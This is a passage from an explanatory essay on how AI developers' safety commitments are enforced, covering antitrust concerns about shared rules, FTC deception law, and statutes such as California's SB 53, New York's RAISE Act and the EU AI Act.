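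Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported exempting small companies. California's safety law, for instance, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would gain nothing by harming them. This is a good answer for a company with twenty employees, but less reassuring for one like Cohere, which hopes to grow into a rival and would then have to follow rules its competitors had helped write.

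The objection that shared rules keep out smaller competitors is strongest against rules with high fixed costs. A $2 million outside audit takes 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 10 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Licences and lengthy compulsory testing have the same effect. A rule against releasing model weights would exclude companies whose business depends on releasing them. Sharing warnings about attacks costs little, and a newcomer can usually obey a ban on breaking into other people's computers as cheaply as OpenAI can.

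A joint slowdown is a less obvious case. If only the leaders slow down, everyone else can catch up, so a voluntary pact would be a poor way to keep newcomers out. It becomes a useful barrier when the leaders also persuade the government to restrain companies outside the pact. Ferguson was right to worry more about that combination than about either request alone.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

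The FTC also enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, which can apply to a company that breaks its own published rules. The agency must prove that the company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

Suppose a company advertises that it tests every model for three months, then releases one after three weeks, and a hospital buys it because of the claim. The FTC would have a strong case. The case would be weak if the company had written only that it "may" test for three months, or that developers in general "should". Much of the White House accord is worded this way. Promises made to governments, such as the Seoul commitments, also raise the question of whether customers knew or cared about them.

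The FTC usually orders the company to stop the deception. These orders often last twenty years and can require regular outside assessments. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the FTC to recover money for customers in a first case. Breaking an order is much more expensive. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

Under deception law, a company must be honest about its rule, but the rule can be weak. A company can usually weaken a policy legally if it announces the change first, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its pledge to pause. It can also avoid liability by promising less, as its lawyers may well advise. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that, in September, senators were preparing a measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for some AI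 companies. Such requirements would make it harder for those companies to avoid liability by saying nothing.

### Statutes that hold companies to their policies

California, New York and the European Union have gone beyond deception law by requiring large developers to have safety policies in the first place.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
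| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Illinois' SB 315 adds outside audits. An auditor can discover that a company isn't following its framework, whereas a state that only receives the company's documents may not find out until there is an accident or an employee complains.

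The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers risk assessment, security and, in many cases, outside evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

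An American fine of $1 million would hardly deter a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion from skipping a month of tests, since the company takes in that much about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million. Even with small fines, a U.S. state lawsuit can damage the company by exposing internal documents and alarming customers.

Enforcement has barely begun. The duties in New York's law haven't taken effect, and the EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. In California, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed in February that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had written the rules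 the state was supposed to enforce, but their meaning was still disputed.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In September, senators were discussing a federal bill that would require developers to show they were taking reasonable precautions and let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test their products. It would also block states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The bill was unlikely to pass, because Trump had suggested that existing powers were enough.

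### Whether an enforced rule is still shared

A statute can make rivals behave alike even if none of them signed or supports it. Whether they then share a rule depends on the statute. California lets each developer write its own framework, so if Meta's threshold is looser than OpenAI's, the state holds the two companies to different limits. The rule they share is that each must publish a policy and follow it. The EU code comes closer to a common text, but some companies may have signed it mainly because that was the easiest way to satisfy the regulator.

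The same law can also be a shared rule for some companies and an imposed one for others. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before California adopted it, and would presumably follow similar rules if the law didn't exist. A developer that opposed the law might obey it only for fear of a lawsuit. By Rawls's test, that developer's compliance would be a modus vivendi with the state, and it would end if Congress overrode the law.

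This difference often doesn't matter to the companies' rivals. If the state reliably catches anyone who skips a required test, Anthropic can run its own tests without worrying about free riders, whatever the others think of the law. The difference matters more where inspectors can't see much. An official can check that a company tested a model for biological risks, but may not notice that the testers avoided the questions most likely to reveal a problem. To prevent that, the state still depends on people inside the company who want the test to work.
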